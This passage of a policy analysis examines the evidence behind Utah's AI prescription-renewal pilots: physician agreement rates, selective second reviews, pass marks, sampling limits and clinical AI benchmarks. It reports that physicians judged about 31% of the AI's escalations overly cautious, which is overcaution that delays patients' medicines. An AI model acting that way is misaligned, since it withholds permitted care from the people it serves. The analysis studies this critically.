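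If reviewers caught 90% of the planted errors in the audit, the medical organisations would have a strong case for keeping pre-issuance review. If they caught a third, that review would protect few patients, and Utah could reduce it with little loss of safety. But Utah could not then use those reviewers' approvals as proof that the software was safe, because their 91% acceptance rate would include most of the errors they had missed. The state must approve each move to phase two, so it could require the audit first.

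## What agreement rates and reviewed cases can prove

Utah judges its renewal pilots mainly by how often physicians accept the AI's decisions and how many cases they have reviewed. In April, the Utah Department of Commerce invited the medical board to evaluate Doctronic's system by its agreement rates and escalation figures. The first published results are fairly good for a new system, but they come from the company's own physicians, who knew what the AI had recommended. The planned case counts are also too small to rule out rare, serious errors.

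### The first five months

The state published the results in May. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, which quotes the state's data sheet, reported that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for reasons such as complications or the need for new laboratory tests. The reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information first, such as a confirmatory laboratory result.

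A second physician then looked at the cases in which the first had wanted more information. According to Fierce Healthcare, at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the AI had recommended one. Physicians also considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

Neither account gives the number of cases, although Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If physicians reviewed 100 recommended renewals, the true agreement rate could plausibly be between 84% and 95%. If they reviewed 1,000, the range would narrow to 89–93%.

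The 9% may still have been safe approvals, since a doctor who asks for a blood test may find the result is normal. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote that the disagreements reported so far ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk" on a published rating scale. That is reassuring, but Doctronic supplied the analyses, and they cover only cases where a physician objected, so a dangerous renewal that the physician also approved would have no risk rating.

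A larger weakness is that the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The company needs good figures before the state will let it reduce review, and it also has a financial reason to want less review. IT Brief UK reported that Doctronic would charge $4 per renewal in the early phase, which would pay for little of a doctor's time.

The physicians also knew the AI's recommendation when they decided. In the experiments with planted errors, doctors in that position often accepted bad advice. The 91% therefore includes an unknown number of renewals that the physicians approved only because the AI had. The physicians also worked from the information the AI had gathered, so if it failed to ask about a new symptom, they could approve a renewal they would otherwise have refused.

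### Second opinions on disagreements only

Yesil (2026), in *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills*, describes agreement as "climbing" to 97% after secondary review. The second physician saw only the cases in which the first had objected, so the second review could turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. The figure could therefore only rise or stay the same, though "climbing" could suggest that the AI looked better on closer inspection.

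If the second physicians had decided each disputed case by tossing a coin, the agreement rate would still have risen from 91% to 95.5%. If they had accepted disputed renewals as often as the first physicians accepted renewals overall, it would have reached 99%. They accepted about two thirds of the disputed renewals, well below 91%, which suggests that the first physicians had picked out cases that were more doubtful than average.

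A fair second review would include renewals that the first physician accepted. If a second physician had asked for more information in 5% of those, both physicians would have approved 86% of the AI's recommendations. The same AI recommendations could then produce an agreement rate of 86%, 91% or 97%, depending on which renewals get a second review and how the state counts the results. The best published figure to use is 91%, because it does not depend on the selective second review.

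### The results in a two-by-two table

The 91% also leaves out the escalations. The table below includes them by applying the published percentages to 1,000 hypothetical requests. It counts physicians who wanted more information as not yet renewing, and physicians who called an escalation overly cautious as willing to renew. It also assumes that a physician assessed every escalation.

| | Physician would renew | Physician would not renew yet | Total |
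|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| AI escalated the case | 87 | 193 | 280 |
| Total | 742 | 258 | 1,000 |

The AI and the physician agreed in 848 cases (655 + 193), or about 85%. Most requests were suitable for renewal, so software that approved every request without reading it would still have agreed with the physicians 74% of the time.

Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance. If the AI and the physicians had kept their overall rates of approval but decided at random, they would have agreed in (0.72 × 0.742) + (0.28 × 0.258) = 60.6% of cases. Kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement they covered:

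κ = (0.848 − 0.606) / (1 − 0.606) ≈ 0.61

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. By this measure, the system clearly distinguishes between suitable and unsuitable requests but is far from matching its reviewers. If the table used the 97% figure, overall agreement would rise to 89% and kappa to 0.71, although the AI's decisions would be the same.

Kappa treats both kinds of disagreement alike, even though the 65 disputed approvals may include renewals that could hurt someone, while the 87 unnecessary escalations take time and delay the patient's medicine. A company can therefore improve its agreement rate while making the system more dangerous.

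Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more medications. If that tuning turned all 87 unnecessary escalations into approvals, but also approved renewals for 10 of the 193 patients whom the AI had been right to escalate, overall agreement would rise from 85% to about 93%. Ten more patients would also get a renewal that a physician would have held back. The state seems aware of this trade-off. When the AI office discussed reducing the system's caution in the data sheet, it said "we aren't rushing to see that happen".

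But the saving in doctors' time depends partly on that tuning. At the current rate, 280 of every 1,000 requests would go to a clinician even in phase three. Sampling 5–10% of the 720 approvals would add 36 to 72 reviews, so clinicians would still see about a third of all requests.

### How often doctors agree with each other

The State of Utah told its medical board that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. This is a good reason not to expect 100% agreement. If two careful doctors reach different decisions in 9% of cases, a system that agrees with doctors 91% of the time may be doing about as well as another doctor would.

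But the published second reviews cannot support that claim, because they cover only disputed cases. In those cases, the second physician disagreed with the first about two thirds of the time. To measure how often doctors agree in general, two doctors would have to assess the same random sample of requests, including the easy ones. The state may have such data, but the published percentages do not include it.

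Agreement rates can also be equal even when the mistakes differ in severity. Two doctors might disagree about whether a year-old cholesterol test is recent enough, while the AI might disagree with both of them because it overlooked a pregnancy. Each kind of disagreement could occur in 9% of cases, but the AI's would be far more serious. The state told the board that the disagreements were generally mild, which partly answers this worry. The independent evaluators should still count serious errors separately for the AI and for doctors.

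### Legion's pass marks

Legion Health would need a much higher agreement rate than Doctronic has had. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires agreement above 98% in Legion's first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements. At Doctronic's rate of 91%, physicians would object to 22 or 23 of 250 recommended renewals. Even at 97%, they would object to seven or eight.

The state's summary of Legion's terms mentions only an "agreement rate", so it is unclear whether unnecessary escalations also count as disagreements. If they do, Doctronic's overall rate of 85% would mean about 38 disagreements, and a cautious system could fail for escalating too often.

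Legion's patients must be stable and its list of medicines is narrow, so a higher agreement rate is plausible. But if doctors agree with each other only about 91% of the time, a result above 98% would need an explanation. The cases might be unusually easy, or the reviewers might be going along with the AI. The pass mark also gives company physicians a reason not to object, since a fifth objection would keep Legion in its first phase.

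Chance also affects whether a system passes. The next table gives the probability that a system would meet each of Legion's pass marks, depending on how often physicians would disagree with it in the long run. The calculation assumes that each request is independent of the others.

| Long-run disagreement | Passes first 250 (at most 4 disagreements) | Passes next 1,000 (at most 9 disagreements) |
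|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 99% | 97% |
| 1% | 89% | 46% |
| 2% | 44% | Under 1% |
| 3% | 13% | Almost never |

A system with a true disagreement rate of 3%, above the 2% that the 98% standard allows, would pass the first test about one time in eight. If a company could try again with the next 250 requests after each failure, its chance of passing within three attempts would be 34%. The second test would almost certainly stop such a system, but in that phase physicians review prescriptions after they go out. By the end of the phase, about 30 patients would have received renewals that a physician disagreed with, if all the disagreements concerned approvals.

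The larger problem is that the pass marks depend on how often reviewers object, not on how often the system is wrong. Suppose 3% of a system's approvals are unsafe, but reviewers notice only one in three, as the doctors in Biro's simulation did. If they raise no other objections, they will disagree with 1% of approvals. The system would then have an 89% chance of passing the first test and a 46% chance of passing the second. Raising the pass mark would not fix this, because less attentive reviewers make any pass mark easier to meet.

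### What a run of safe cases rules out

Even if nothing went wrong, the pilots' planned case counts would also leave considerable uncertainty about the rate of harm. If 250 renewals caused no harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, because a system with that rate would have about a 5% chance of harming no one in 250 renewals. After 1,000 renewals without harm, the limit would fall to about 0.3%.

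Dividing three by the number of cases gives a quick estimate of these limits. For a service that handles 1,000 renewals a month, 1.2% would mean 12 harmed patients a month and 0.3% would mean three. To show with the same confidence that harm affects fewer than one renewal in 1,000, the state would need about 3,000 renewals without harm. For one in 10,000, it would need about 30,000.

These calculations assume that someone would notice the harm. Under the signed agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic must report any adverse outcome of a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware". A patient who goes to hospital with a bleeding ulcer may never tell the company that renewed her blood thinner. No serious incidents were reported in the first three months, which is good news, but following up with every patient would give stronger evidence.

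Physicians in phase one stop some of the AI's approvals before the medicine reaches patients, so a clean record in that phase cannot show what would have happened without them.

Repeat users weaken the evidence further. Doctronic's other co-founder, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately for a second or third prescription. If a patient renews three medicines in one evening and forgets to mention her kidney disease each time, all three renewals share the same mistake. In the worst case, 250 prescriptions for patients with three medicines each would provide only as much evidence as 83 separate patients. Even if none of those 83 were harmed, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3.6%. Utah now counts prescriptions for each medication group, and it should also report how many different patients received them.

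### What monthly samples can find

In phase three, Doctronic's physicians would review 5–10% of renewals each month. The table shows how likely they are to find a serious error that occurs once in 1,000 renewals, if the service handles 1,000 renewals a month. The last two columns assume that reviewers notice one third or two thirds of the errors in the renewals they review.

| Renewals reviewed | Sample contains at least one such error | Reviewers notice at least one (catch rate of one third) | Reviewers notice at least one (catch rate of two thirds) |
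|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (5% for a month) | 4.9% | 1.7% | 3.3% |
| 100 (10% for a month) | 9.5% | 3.3% | 6.5% |
| 600 (5% for a year) | 45% | 18% | 33% |
| 1,200 (10% for a year) | 70% | 33% | 55% |

About 12 patients a year would receive such a renewal. Even if fairly attentive reviewers checked a 10% sample, there is a 45% chance they would go a whole year without noticing one. If they did find one error in 600 renewals, they would know the problem exists but have little idea how common it is. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 24,000 to one in 110.

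The number of cases reviewed matters more than the percentage. A service with 10,000 renewals a month would review 500 under a 5% rule, with a 39% chance that the sample contains the same kind of error. A small service under the same rule would learn much less. Utah could set a minimum number of monthly reviews for every company instead of relying on a percentage.

The state could also direct the reviews towards the riskiest medicines. Suppose 30 of 1,000 monthly renewals are for blood thinners. A random 5% sample would contain 50 renewals, and on average only one or two would be for blood thinners. Physicians could instead review all 30, plus 20 of the other renewals, in about the same time. They would need to choose the 20 at random so that the state could estimate the error rate for the other medicines.

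### Many medicines and changing software

Doctronic's formulary has about 190 medicines. If the first 250 prescriptions were spread evenly, each medicine would appear once or twice. Even the 2,250 prescriptions that phase one may now require would provide only about 12 per medicine. If none of those 12 had a problem, the true problem rate could still be as high as 22%. In practice, patients use some medicines far more than others, so a few common ones could supply most of the evidence and some might not appear at all.

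Separate counts for each medication group help, but only if the medicines in a group have similar risks. If Utah uses the classes in the signed formulary, one group would combine hay-fever tablets such as loratadine with prednisone, a steroid, and hydroxychloroquine, a medicine for lupus and rheumatoid arthritis. Another would combine aspirin with the blood thinner apixaban. If 90% of the 250 prescriptions in the first group were for allergies and asthma, only 25 would be for anything else. Even if those 25 showed no problems, the true problem rate could be as high as 11%.

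Treating every medicine as a separate test would be too strict, because the software matches names, reads labels and asks about allergies in much the same way for each request. Success with lisinopril is therefore some evidence about losartan, a similar blood-pressure medicine, but weaker evidence about whether the software recognises the warning signs of bleeding. The state could combine evidence about the shared steps and require separate evidence wherever a medicine has a particular danger.

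Software changes pose a similar problem. In its proposal, Doctronic promises regular updates to its guidelines and safety parameters, and says it will use clinical outcomes to improve its training protocols. These updates may well improve the system, but if the company changed it four times during the first 250 renewals, each of the five versions might have handled only about 50. Even if the version patients now use caused no harm in 50 renewals, its true rate of harm could be as high as about 5.8%.

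Michelle Mello warned in a JAMA Health Forum commentary, quoted by TechTarget, that once people have accepted an AI system, its vendor may be able to make significant changes with less scrutiny. Utah should restart the count when Doctronic replaces the underlying language model or changes the rules for approval and escalation, but it doesn't need to for minor changes such as correcting a spelling mistake.

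Doctronic could speed this up by running each new version on requests that physicians have already assessed. If the new version approved a request that the old one had rightly escalated, the company would know before any patient was affected. But replaying saved conversations tests only the final decision. A new version might ask different questions, and the old transcripts would not contain the patients' answers. The company would need new interviews to test the questioning.

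### The independent evaluation

The state has started an independent evaluation of the Doctronic pilot, but no results appear to have been published by early December 2026. On 12 October, Yesil was still relying on the figures from May.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status note mentions a report by a third-party red team, a group of testers who deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The testers identified potential vulnerabilities when users behave adversarially. The office concluded that the pilot's safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users, and that hard stops prevent the unauthorised supply of controlled substances. The red team's findings are useful evidence about misuse, but they do not measure how often the system makes a mistake when an honest patient forgets something.

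The state also told its medical board that it had added third-party validation of the data Doctronic reports. Validation can show whether the company counted its cases correctly. But an unsafe approval that the reviewing physicians missed would still correctly be counted as an agreement, so the evaluators also have to judge the medical decisions.

Utah has built outside checks into at least one newer contract. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which covers Nolla Health's acne service, lets the company share patient data with auditors the office has vetted. The auditors may use the data for "statistical validation" if it does not identify individual patients. Doctronic's signed agreement has no equivalent clause. Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*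 (2026) reported that the office had also agreed with other organisations, including University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, that they would try out AI tools and share their findings with the state. Health systems could be especially useful evaluators because they have records of what happens to patients after a renewal.

Within 30 days of the agreement's end, Doctronic must give the state a final report that covers any complaints, legal action and harm to users. If the agreement ended on 24 October without an extension, that report was due by 23 November.

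### Blinded review and patient outcomes

A blinded review would provide a much more informative agreement rate. Evaluators would draw a random sample of requests, including both approvals and escalations. Two physicians with no ties to Doctronic would assess each request without seeing the AI's decision or each other's. They would need the patient's medical record and a chance to ask questions to find problems the AI had missed.

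A panel would then settle the disagreements and rate how much harm each wrong decision could cause, without knowing which decision came from the software. Evaluators could compare how often the AI disagrees with a doctor and how often two doctors disagree, which would directly test the state's claim about doctors. With 500 requests, they could measure an agreement rate of around 91% to within about 2.5 percentage points. If the rate fell to 80% once reviewers could no longer see the AI's answer, Utah would have good reason to think the original figure was too high.

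Even a blinded review measures opinions about a decision, and two good doctors can both be wrong, so the state also needs to know what happens to patients. Doctronic's phase-one benchmarks cover approvals, agreement with physicians and whether prescriptions reach the pharmacy. Later phases add escalations, patient satisfaction and speed. Clinical outcomes are covered only in an annual review during phase three.

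The state's general guidance, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, is more ambitious. It describes an end-of-pilot report that covers safety and public-health benefits, such as better adherence and fewer emergency visits. The American College of Physicians also wants adverse-event reporting before any move to autonomous renewal. Evaluators could measure outcomes more accurately by checking hospital and pharmacy records for every patient who consents, instead of waiting for someone to report a problem.

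They would also need a comparison group, because patients who choose an AI service may be younger, healthier or more organised than others. The fairest approach would be to randomly assign willing patients to AI renewal or to a clinician, then compare hospital visits, dangerous interactions and days without medicine.

Such a trial would have to be large. If five in 1,000 patients normally suffered serious harm from a medicine during the follow-up period, evaluators would need about 4,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. If the normal rate were one in 1,000, they would need about 23,500 in each group. They would probably detect a difference in days without medicine much sooner, since running out is far more common than serious harm.

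Utah could complete a blinded review of 500 requests while physicians were still checking every renewal. The outcome trial would take longer and might need patients from several companies or states. Until it has the trial results, the state could reduce review first for medicines such as allergy sprays, where a missed error is unlikely to be serious, and keep reviewing blood thinner renewals before they are issued.

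## What benchmarks and trials of clinical AI measure

Developers can test a clinical AI system before it treats anyone, often with a benchmark, a fixed set of cases with an agreed way of scoring the answers. The best-known tests measure diagnosis, and AI systems now do very well on them, sometimes better than doctors. But to renew a prescription, the system mainly has to notice any reason not to continue a medicine that someone else chose. A renewal rarely needs a new diagnosis, so a high score for diagnosis is only indirect evidence that the system can do this.

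### Doctronic's study of 500 urgent-care visits

Doctronic supported its application to Utah with a study by its own staff. *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau et al., 2025) compared the software with clinicians in 500 consecutive urgent-care telehealth visits. The AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and the treatment plans matched in 99.2%. Managed Healthcare Executive reported that these figures convinced the company's founders that their system could renew prescriptions safely, and also impressed the Utah Department of Commerce.

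In each visit, the patient first described her symptoms to the AI in a text chat. The AI wrote a note with at least four possible diagnoses and a plan for tests and treatment. A clinician received this note, saw the patient by video and wrote a second note. OpenAI's language model GPT-4 then compared the two notes. It counted the treatment plans as a match if they were safe and compatible, even if they differed in detail.

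The clinicians could therefore follow the AI's lead, and they evidently relied on its questioning. In the paper's example notes, they often wrote "See intake" in place of the patient's history. Hayat and colleagues acknowledge that the AI's note may have biased the clinicians, and write that their findings "show agreement, not accuracy". But in its proposal to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic cited the study as evidence of its model's "tremendous potential and accuracy".

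A physician reviewed 97 cases in which GPT-4 had judged the AI's and the clinician's diagnoses to be different, and decided that 36 of them were the same diagnosis in different words. In the other 61, the physician preferred the AI's note in 35 cases and the clinician's in nine, and could not choose in 17. Apart from spot checks while developing the method, Hayat and colleagues report no such review of the 405 cases that GPT-4 had counted as matches. The physician's corrections could therefore raise the share of matching diagnoses but not lower it. Utah's second reviews have the same weakness.

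The 99.2% also reflects a lenient standard. GPT-4 scored how similarly a clinician would interpret each case from the two notes, and the average score was only 6.1 out of 10. Hayat and colleagues cite another study of virtual urgent care, at Cedars-Sinai, in which a different AI and the physicians agreed in 56.8% of 461 visits. Experts rated 77% of the AI's recommendations as optimal, compared with 67% of the physicians'. An AI's rate of agreement with doctors therefore doesn't establish how good its advice is, because the doctors can be wrong.

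On its page *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*, Doctronic tells patients that board-certified clinicians "agreed with" its treatment plans in 99.2% of cases. In the study behind that figure, GPT-4 judged the agreement, not the clinicians. All eight authors own shares in Doctronic.

Urgent care also differs from prescription renewal. The patients had a median age of 39, and their most common conditions were sinusitis, influenza and bronchitis. Patients with a sore throat want to talk about it, but someone who just wants more blood-pressure tablets may not think to mention a recent fall or a medicine from another doctor.

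The example notes are more relevant to prescription renewal than the headline figures are. The AI recorded no recent changes in medicines for a 66-year-old woman with a sore, coated throat, but the clinician learned that she had taken metronidazole, an antibiotic, the week before. In another case, the AI recorded that a man was taking a medicine for acid reflux. The clinician found that he took it only when he felt he needed it, and that he also used a second acid reducer. Four published examples cannot give an error rate, but in two of them the AI's note lacked facts about the patient's medicines that a renewal system has to get right.

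### NOHARM

The NOHARM benchmark comes closer to measuring safety. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built it from questions that primary care doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists, which they rewrote to protect patients' identities. They chose 100 cases from ten specialties and made ten variants of each by changing details that should not affect the advice.

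For each case, the researchers listed many things a doctor might do, such as ordering a test or starting a medicine. Three board-certified physicians independently rated every action from 1 to 9:

- **7 to 9:** the AI should recommend the action, so leaving it out is a harmful omission.
- **4 to 6:** the experts consider the action uncertain, and the AI causes no harm either way.
- **1 to 3:** the AI should not recommend the action, so recommending it is a harmful error of commission.

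Ratings further from 5 indicate worse errors. A moderate error counts 8 times as much as a mild one, and a severe error 24 times as much. The researchers call an error severe only if all three physicians rated it severe.

The main score combines precision (how much of the AI's advice was appropriate) and recall (how much of the appropriate advice it gave). Suppose a case has two appropriate actions, a kidney test with a weight of 24 and a reminder about diet with a weight of 1. An AI that gives only the reminder has perfect precision, because it recommended nothing harmful. But its recall is 1/25, or 4%, and its combined score is about 8%:

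F1 = 2 × (1 × 0.04) / (1 + 0.04) ≈ 0.08

In the latest version, from 2026, Wu and colleagues tested 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical references before they answer. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Every model did worse on the variants of the cases, although the right advice had not changed. The four clinical tools had the lowest error rates.

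These percentages do not predict how many patients an AI would injure. The cases were difficult enough for a doctor to ask a specialist, and the harm would occur only if someone treated the AI's answer as complete advice. The automatic grader also often counted an action as missing if the AI had only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. The team ran its main tests in May and June 2026, so newer models may do better.

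The finding about omissions still matters for renewals. If an AI renews metformin without asking about a kidney test, its statements may all be true, so a reviewer who checks them one by one will find no error.

NOHARM also compares AI with doing nothing, which could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any AI tested. Supporters of Utah's pilot make a similar argument when they point to patients who run out of medicine. But the harm depends on the case, since going without apixaban for two weeks could lead to a stroke, while going without an allergy spray would usually cause only a runny nose.

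Companies use NOHARM in their marketing. On its *AI Mode* page, AMBOSS claims first place among 31 systems in an earlier round, and Phull (2026) promotes a rival's result in *Doximity Outranks Frontier Models in Independent Stanford-Harvard Study of Clinical AI Safety*. Wu and colleagues found that the four clinical tools as a group beat the best general models, but they found no significant differences in error rates among the four. A regulator should not choose among them by rank.

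### Supervisors who are less accurate than the AI

Microsoft has reported that its AI system diagnosed cases more accurately than doctors, which raises a difficult question about how doctors would supervise such a system. In October 2026, the company published a study in *Science* of the system, MAI-DxO, which simulates a panel of doctors discussing a case. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases, compared with 36% for generalist doctors who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

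*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on the same system, describes the test, which turns 304 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. The doctor or AI starts with a little information, asks questions, orders tests at a realistic cost and decides when to give a diagnosis. This is more demanding than an examination question that supplies all the facts at once. But the doctors tested were generalists, and a hospital would normally involve specialists in cases this hard. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes and that Microsoft plans a hospital study.

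A supervising doctor's corrections could make such a system less accurate. Suppose the AI gets 830 of 1,000 cases right. A supervisor who corrects a third of the 170 wrong answers fixes about 57. If the same supervisor also changes 10% of the right answers to wrong ones, that spoils 83, and the number of right answers falls to 804. To improve on this AI, a supervisor must be almost five times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one (830 / 170 ≈ 4.9). In Google's g-AMIE study, supervisors' edits worsened more of the AI's diagnoses than they improved.

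The gap also appears in ordinary medicine. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026), a system called Doctorina gave the reference diagnosis in 82% of primary care cases, compared with 57% for physicians. When the researchers also accepted diagnoses from the reference list of alternatives, the scores rose to 97% and 85%, so many of the physicians' "wrong" answers were reasonable possibilities.

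The problem is less serious for renewals. A physician who wrongly stops a safe renewal usually causes a delay, while a physician who replaces a correct diagnosis may start the wrong treatment. The physician may also know something the AI does not, such as the result of a recent blood test, and can use it to catch the AI's errors even if the AI is more accurate when both have the same information.

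NOHARM's randomised study gave 101 generalist physicians six cases each: two with ordinary references, two with a chat interface to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI improved their treatment plans, but they still scored below many AI systems working alone. Physicians who used the chat exchanged fewer than two messages per case on average, and often left out good advice it gave them. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either their original plans or those recommendations alone.

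A service could therefore let reviewers add precautions freely but require a good reason to remove one. For prescription renewals, one physician could stop any approval, but two would have to agree to renew a prescription that the AI had escalated. This would protect some patients from a reviewer's mistake. It would also slow down the many escalations that physicians consider overly cautious, so it makes more sense for blood thinners than for allergy sprays.

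### Diagnosis and treatment

Even an AI that outperforms doctors at diagnosis may choose treatments badly. *Doctorina MedBench* (2026) tested an AI doctor on 254 synthetic cases, in conversations that averaged about 12 exchanges. The AI doctor scored 91% for diagnosis but only 54% for treatment. GPT-5, with only basic instructions, scored 87% for diagnosis and 38% for treatment. The scoring may explain part of the gap, because many illnesses have more than one acceptable treatment. But the result is a good reason not to infer safe prescribing from accurate diagnosis.

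A renewal can be wrong even when the diagnosis and the original treatment were right. For example, a system can correctly identify diabetes but miss the kidney decline that can make metformin unsafe.

The AI reviews of British patients' medicines, described earlier, come closer to this task. The AI in those reviews was better at flagging patients than at identifying all of their problems. Flagging may be enough for a renewal service if a clinician then examines the patient properly, but not if the AI asks about one problem, receives a reassuring answer and renews the prescription despite another problem.

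### Tests in clinics and emergency departments

Studies with real patients test whether a system can handle the way people describe their health. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), patients talked to AMIE, the Google system behind g-AMIE, before seeing a doctor at an urgent-care visit. Doctors rated the effect of the AI conversation in 44 of the study's 98 cases. They considered it harmless or somewhat harmless in 30 and somewhat harmful in one, and had no clear view in the other 13. In 25 of the 44, the doctor thought the conversation had definitely or probably changed what they did.

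This is encouraging evidence that an AI can interview patients without obvious trouble, and that its interviews influence care. But the ratings are doctors' impressions. No doctor chose "very harmful", but with only 44 ratings, the true rate of that rating could be as high as about 7%. A doctor also saw these patients, which would not happen with most renewals in Utah's third phase.

The Kenyan trial described earlier was much larger and did follow patients' health, but it tested advice to clinicians. Neither study tested software that authorises a long-term medicine by itself.

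Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes another study, in which researchers in Boston gave an OpenAI model the cases of emergency patients whom a hospital had already treated, so the test didn't affect anyone's care. They graded its diagnoses at three points, from arrival in the emergency department to admission. The model matched and often outperformed doctors. Utah could test renewals in the same way, by giving the software old requests and checking later records for changes it should have noticed.

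Physicians still do better than AI in some consultations. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) compared primary care physicians with two AI systems in 120 telehealth encounters. The physicians scored 84% for their lists of possible diagnoses, compared with 73% for the better AI, and 90% for their management plans, compared with 82%. With 30 encounters in each group, chance could explain part of these differences. Some of the largest gaps were in empathy and in taking a thorough medical history. Prescription renewal depends heavily on the history because the software must ask about problems the patient has not mentioned.

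### What the test sets leave out

Test cases usually contain more information than a renewal request. When a doctor or AI in Microsoft's simulation orders a test that is missing from the original case, another language model can invent a plausible result. Wu and colleagues added details to some NOHARM cases so that experts could judge them. Both choices make scoring fairer, but they also remove the common problem of missing information. Doctronic's software may have to decide without the kidney test, and the safe response may be to report that it lacks enough information.

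Patients may also hide information from the software without malice. A patient who fears losing his medicine may say that he feels fine, and one in a hurry may answer "no" to every question about side effects. Deliberate misuse is a separate risk, and the red team mentioned by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy found vulnerabilities to it.

These benchmarks contain too few cases to detect rare dangers. NOHARM has 1,100 tasks, but a model that fails one case tends to fail its variants too. After a standard statistical correction for this, the tasks provide about as much information as 115 to 185 separate cases. That is enough to compare systems on common kinds of error, but not to find a dangerous drug combination that occurs once in several thousand renewals.

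These studies also don't measure later outcomes. NOHARM records what experts think could happen to a patient, and Hayat and colleagues did not follow up their 500 patients. Experts can tell that a missed kidney test is dangerous, but they can only estimate how often it causes injury. No test that ends with a single answer would detect a patient's slow decline over four 90-day renewals.

### Components of a renewal benchmark

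A benchmark for renewals could reuse much of NOHARM, but it would have to test the whole process, from the photograph of the label to the decision. The table lists the parts that would most help settle the dispute in Utah.

| Component | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Requests with the same incomplete records that the software has in practice | Whether the AI escalates when it lacks a necessary fact |
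| Pairs of requests that differ in one important fact | Whether the AI changes its decision when it should |
| Pairs that differ only in wording or irrelevant details | Whether its decision stays the same |
| Simulated patients who want the medicine and mention problems only if asked | Whether the AI's questions find the danger |
| A series of renewals for the same patient | Whether the AI notices a slow decline |
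| Doctors who handle the same requests, some alone and some as reviewers of the AI | Whether review makes the AI's decisions safer, and how both compare with ordinary care |

The benchmark should score unsafe approvals and unnecessary escalations separately. Suppose a test has 200 requests, half of them unsafe to renew. One system escalates 20 safe requests but approves nothing unsafe, so it is right 90% of the time. Another approves two renewals that could cause severe harm but makes no other mistakes, so it is right 99% of the time. If each unnecessary delay counts as a mild harm, the first system gets 20 penalty points under NOHARM's weights and the second gets 48. Delays to essential medicines would need a higher weight. The benchmark should also report the scores for approving every request and for refusing every request, so readers can see how much the AI's judgement adds.

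Averages can also hide a serious weakness. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm from what language models leave out on a scale of 0 to 4. GPT-5.2 scored 4 in one scenario about harm reduction, where four of the five other models scored 1, but it scored 0 in several other scenarios. A renewal system that handles blood-pressure tablets perfectly could have a similar weakness with pregnancy, so results need to be reported separately for each major danger.

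Doctors' time would be the main expense, since NOHARM needed 12,747 expert ratings. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) proposes a jury of language models to make such evaluations easier to scale. It would be safer for doctors to decide which renewals are unsafe and for software to check the AI's answers against those decisions. NOHARM's automatic grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other (kappa of 0.80 versus 0.78).

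An independent body should keep most of the cases private. When Wu and colleagues deliberately trained a model on NOHARM's public cases, it scored almost perfectly on those cases but not on the private ones. With a private set, Utah could rerun the benchmark each time Doctronic changed its software, and the company could not train the software on the answers beforehand.

The comparison with doctors would be most directly relevant to deciding how much review to keep. It would show how many dangers reviewers catch, as an audit with planted errors would, and whether the AI alone does at least as well as doctors working without it. If the AI and its reviewers missed the same dangers, the state would need to give them better information before changing the amount of review.

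## Whether the reviewer has the information a renewal needs

A physician who reviews an AI renewal can catch an error only if something in the file points to it. Doctronic's file contains the patient's answers, a photograph of the label and a list of medicines pharmacies have dispensed. That is probably enough to renew an allergy spray safely. For many other medicines on the formulary, the reason not to renew may be a test result that neither the software nor the reviewer has.

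### A patient with failing kidneys

Suppose a 68-year-old man takes metformin for diabetes. When his doctor last prescribed it, his eGFR, a blood-test estimate of how well the kidneys filter, was 58. A hospital repeated the test in September and got 27. Metformin's US prescribing information rules out the drug below 30, because metformin can build up in the body and contribute to lactic acidosis, which can be fatal. The hospital's letter is still in his doctor's inbox. The man feels well, as people with declining kidney function often do.

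He asks Doctronic for another 90 days. His name matches the label, and Surescripts shows that he has collected his tablets on time and has no newer prescription. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's agreement with Doctronic, the software has to ask about "completion of appropriate surveillance laboratory tests". He had a blood test in September, so he truthfully says yes. Nobody asks what the test found, which he couldn't have answered, and the software approves the renewal.

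The reviewing physician reads a consistent interview with no false statements and agrees with the AI's recommendation to renew. Automation bias plays no part in this, since a physician who had never seen the recommendation would probably have approved the renewal too. A slower queue or a blinded review would therefore not help if it used the same file. The state would count the case as an agreement.

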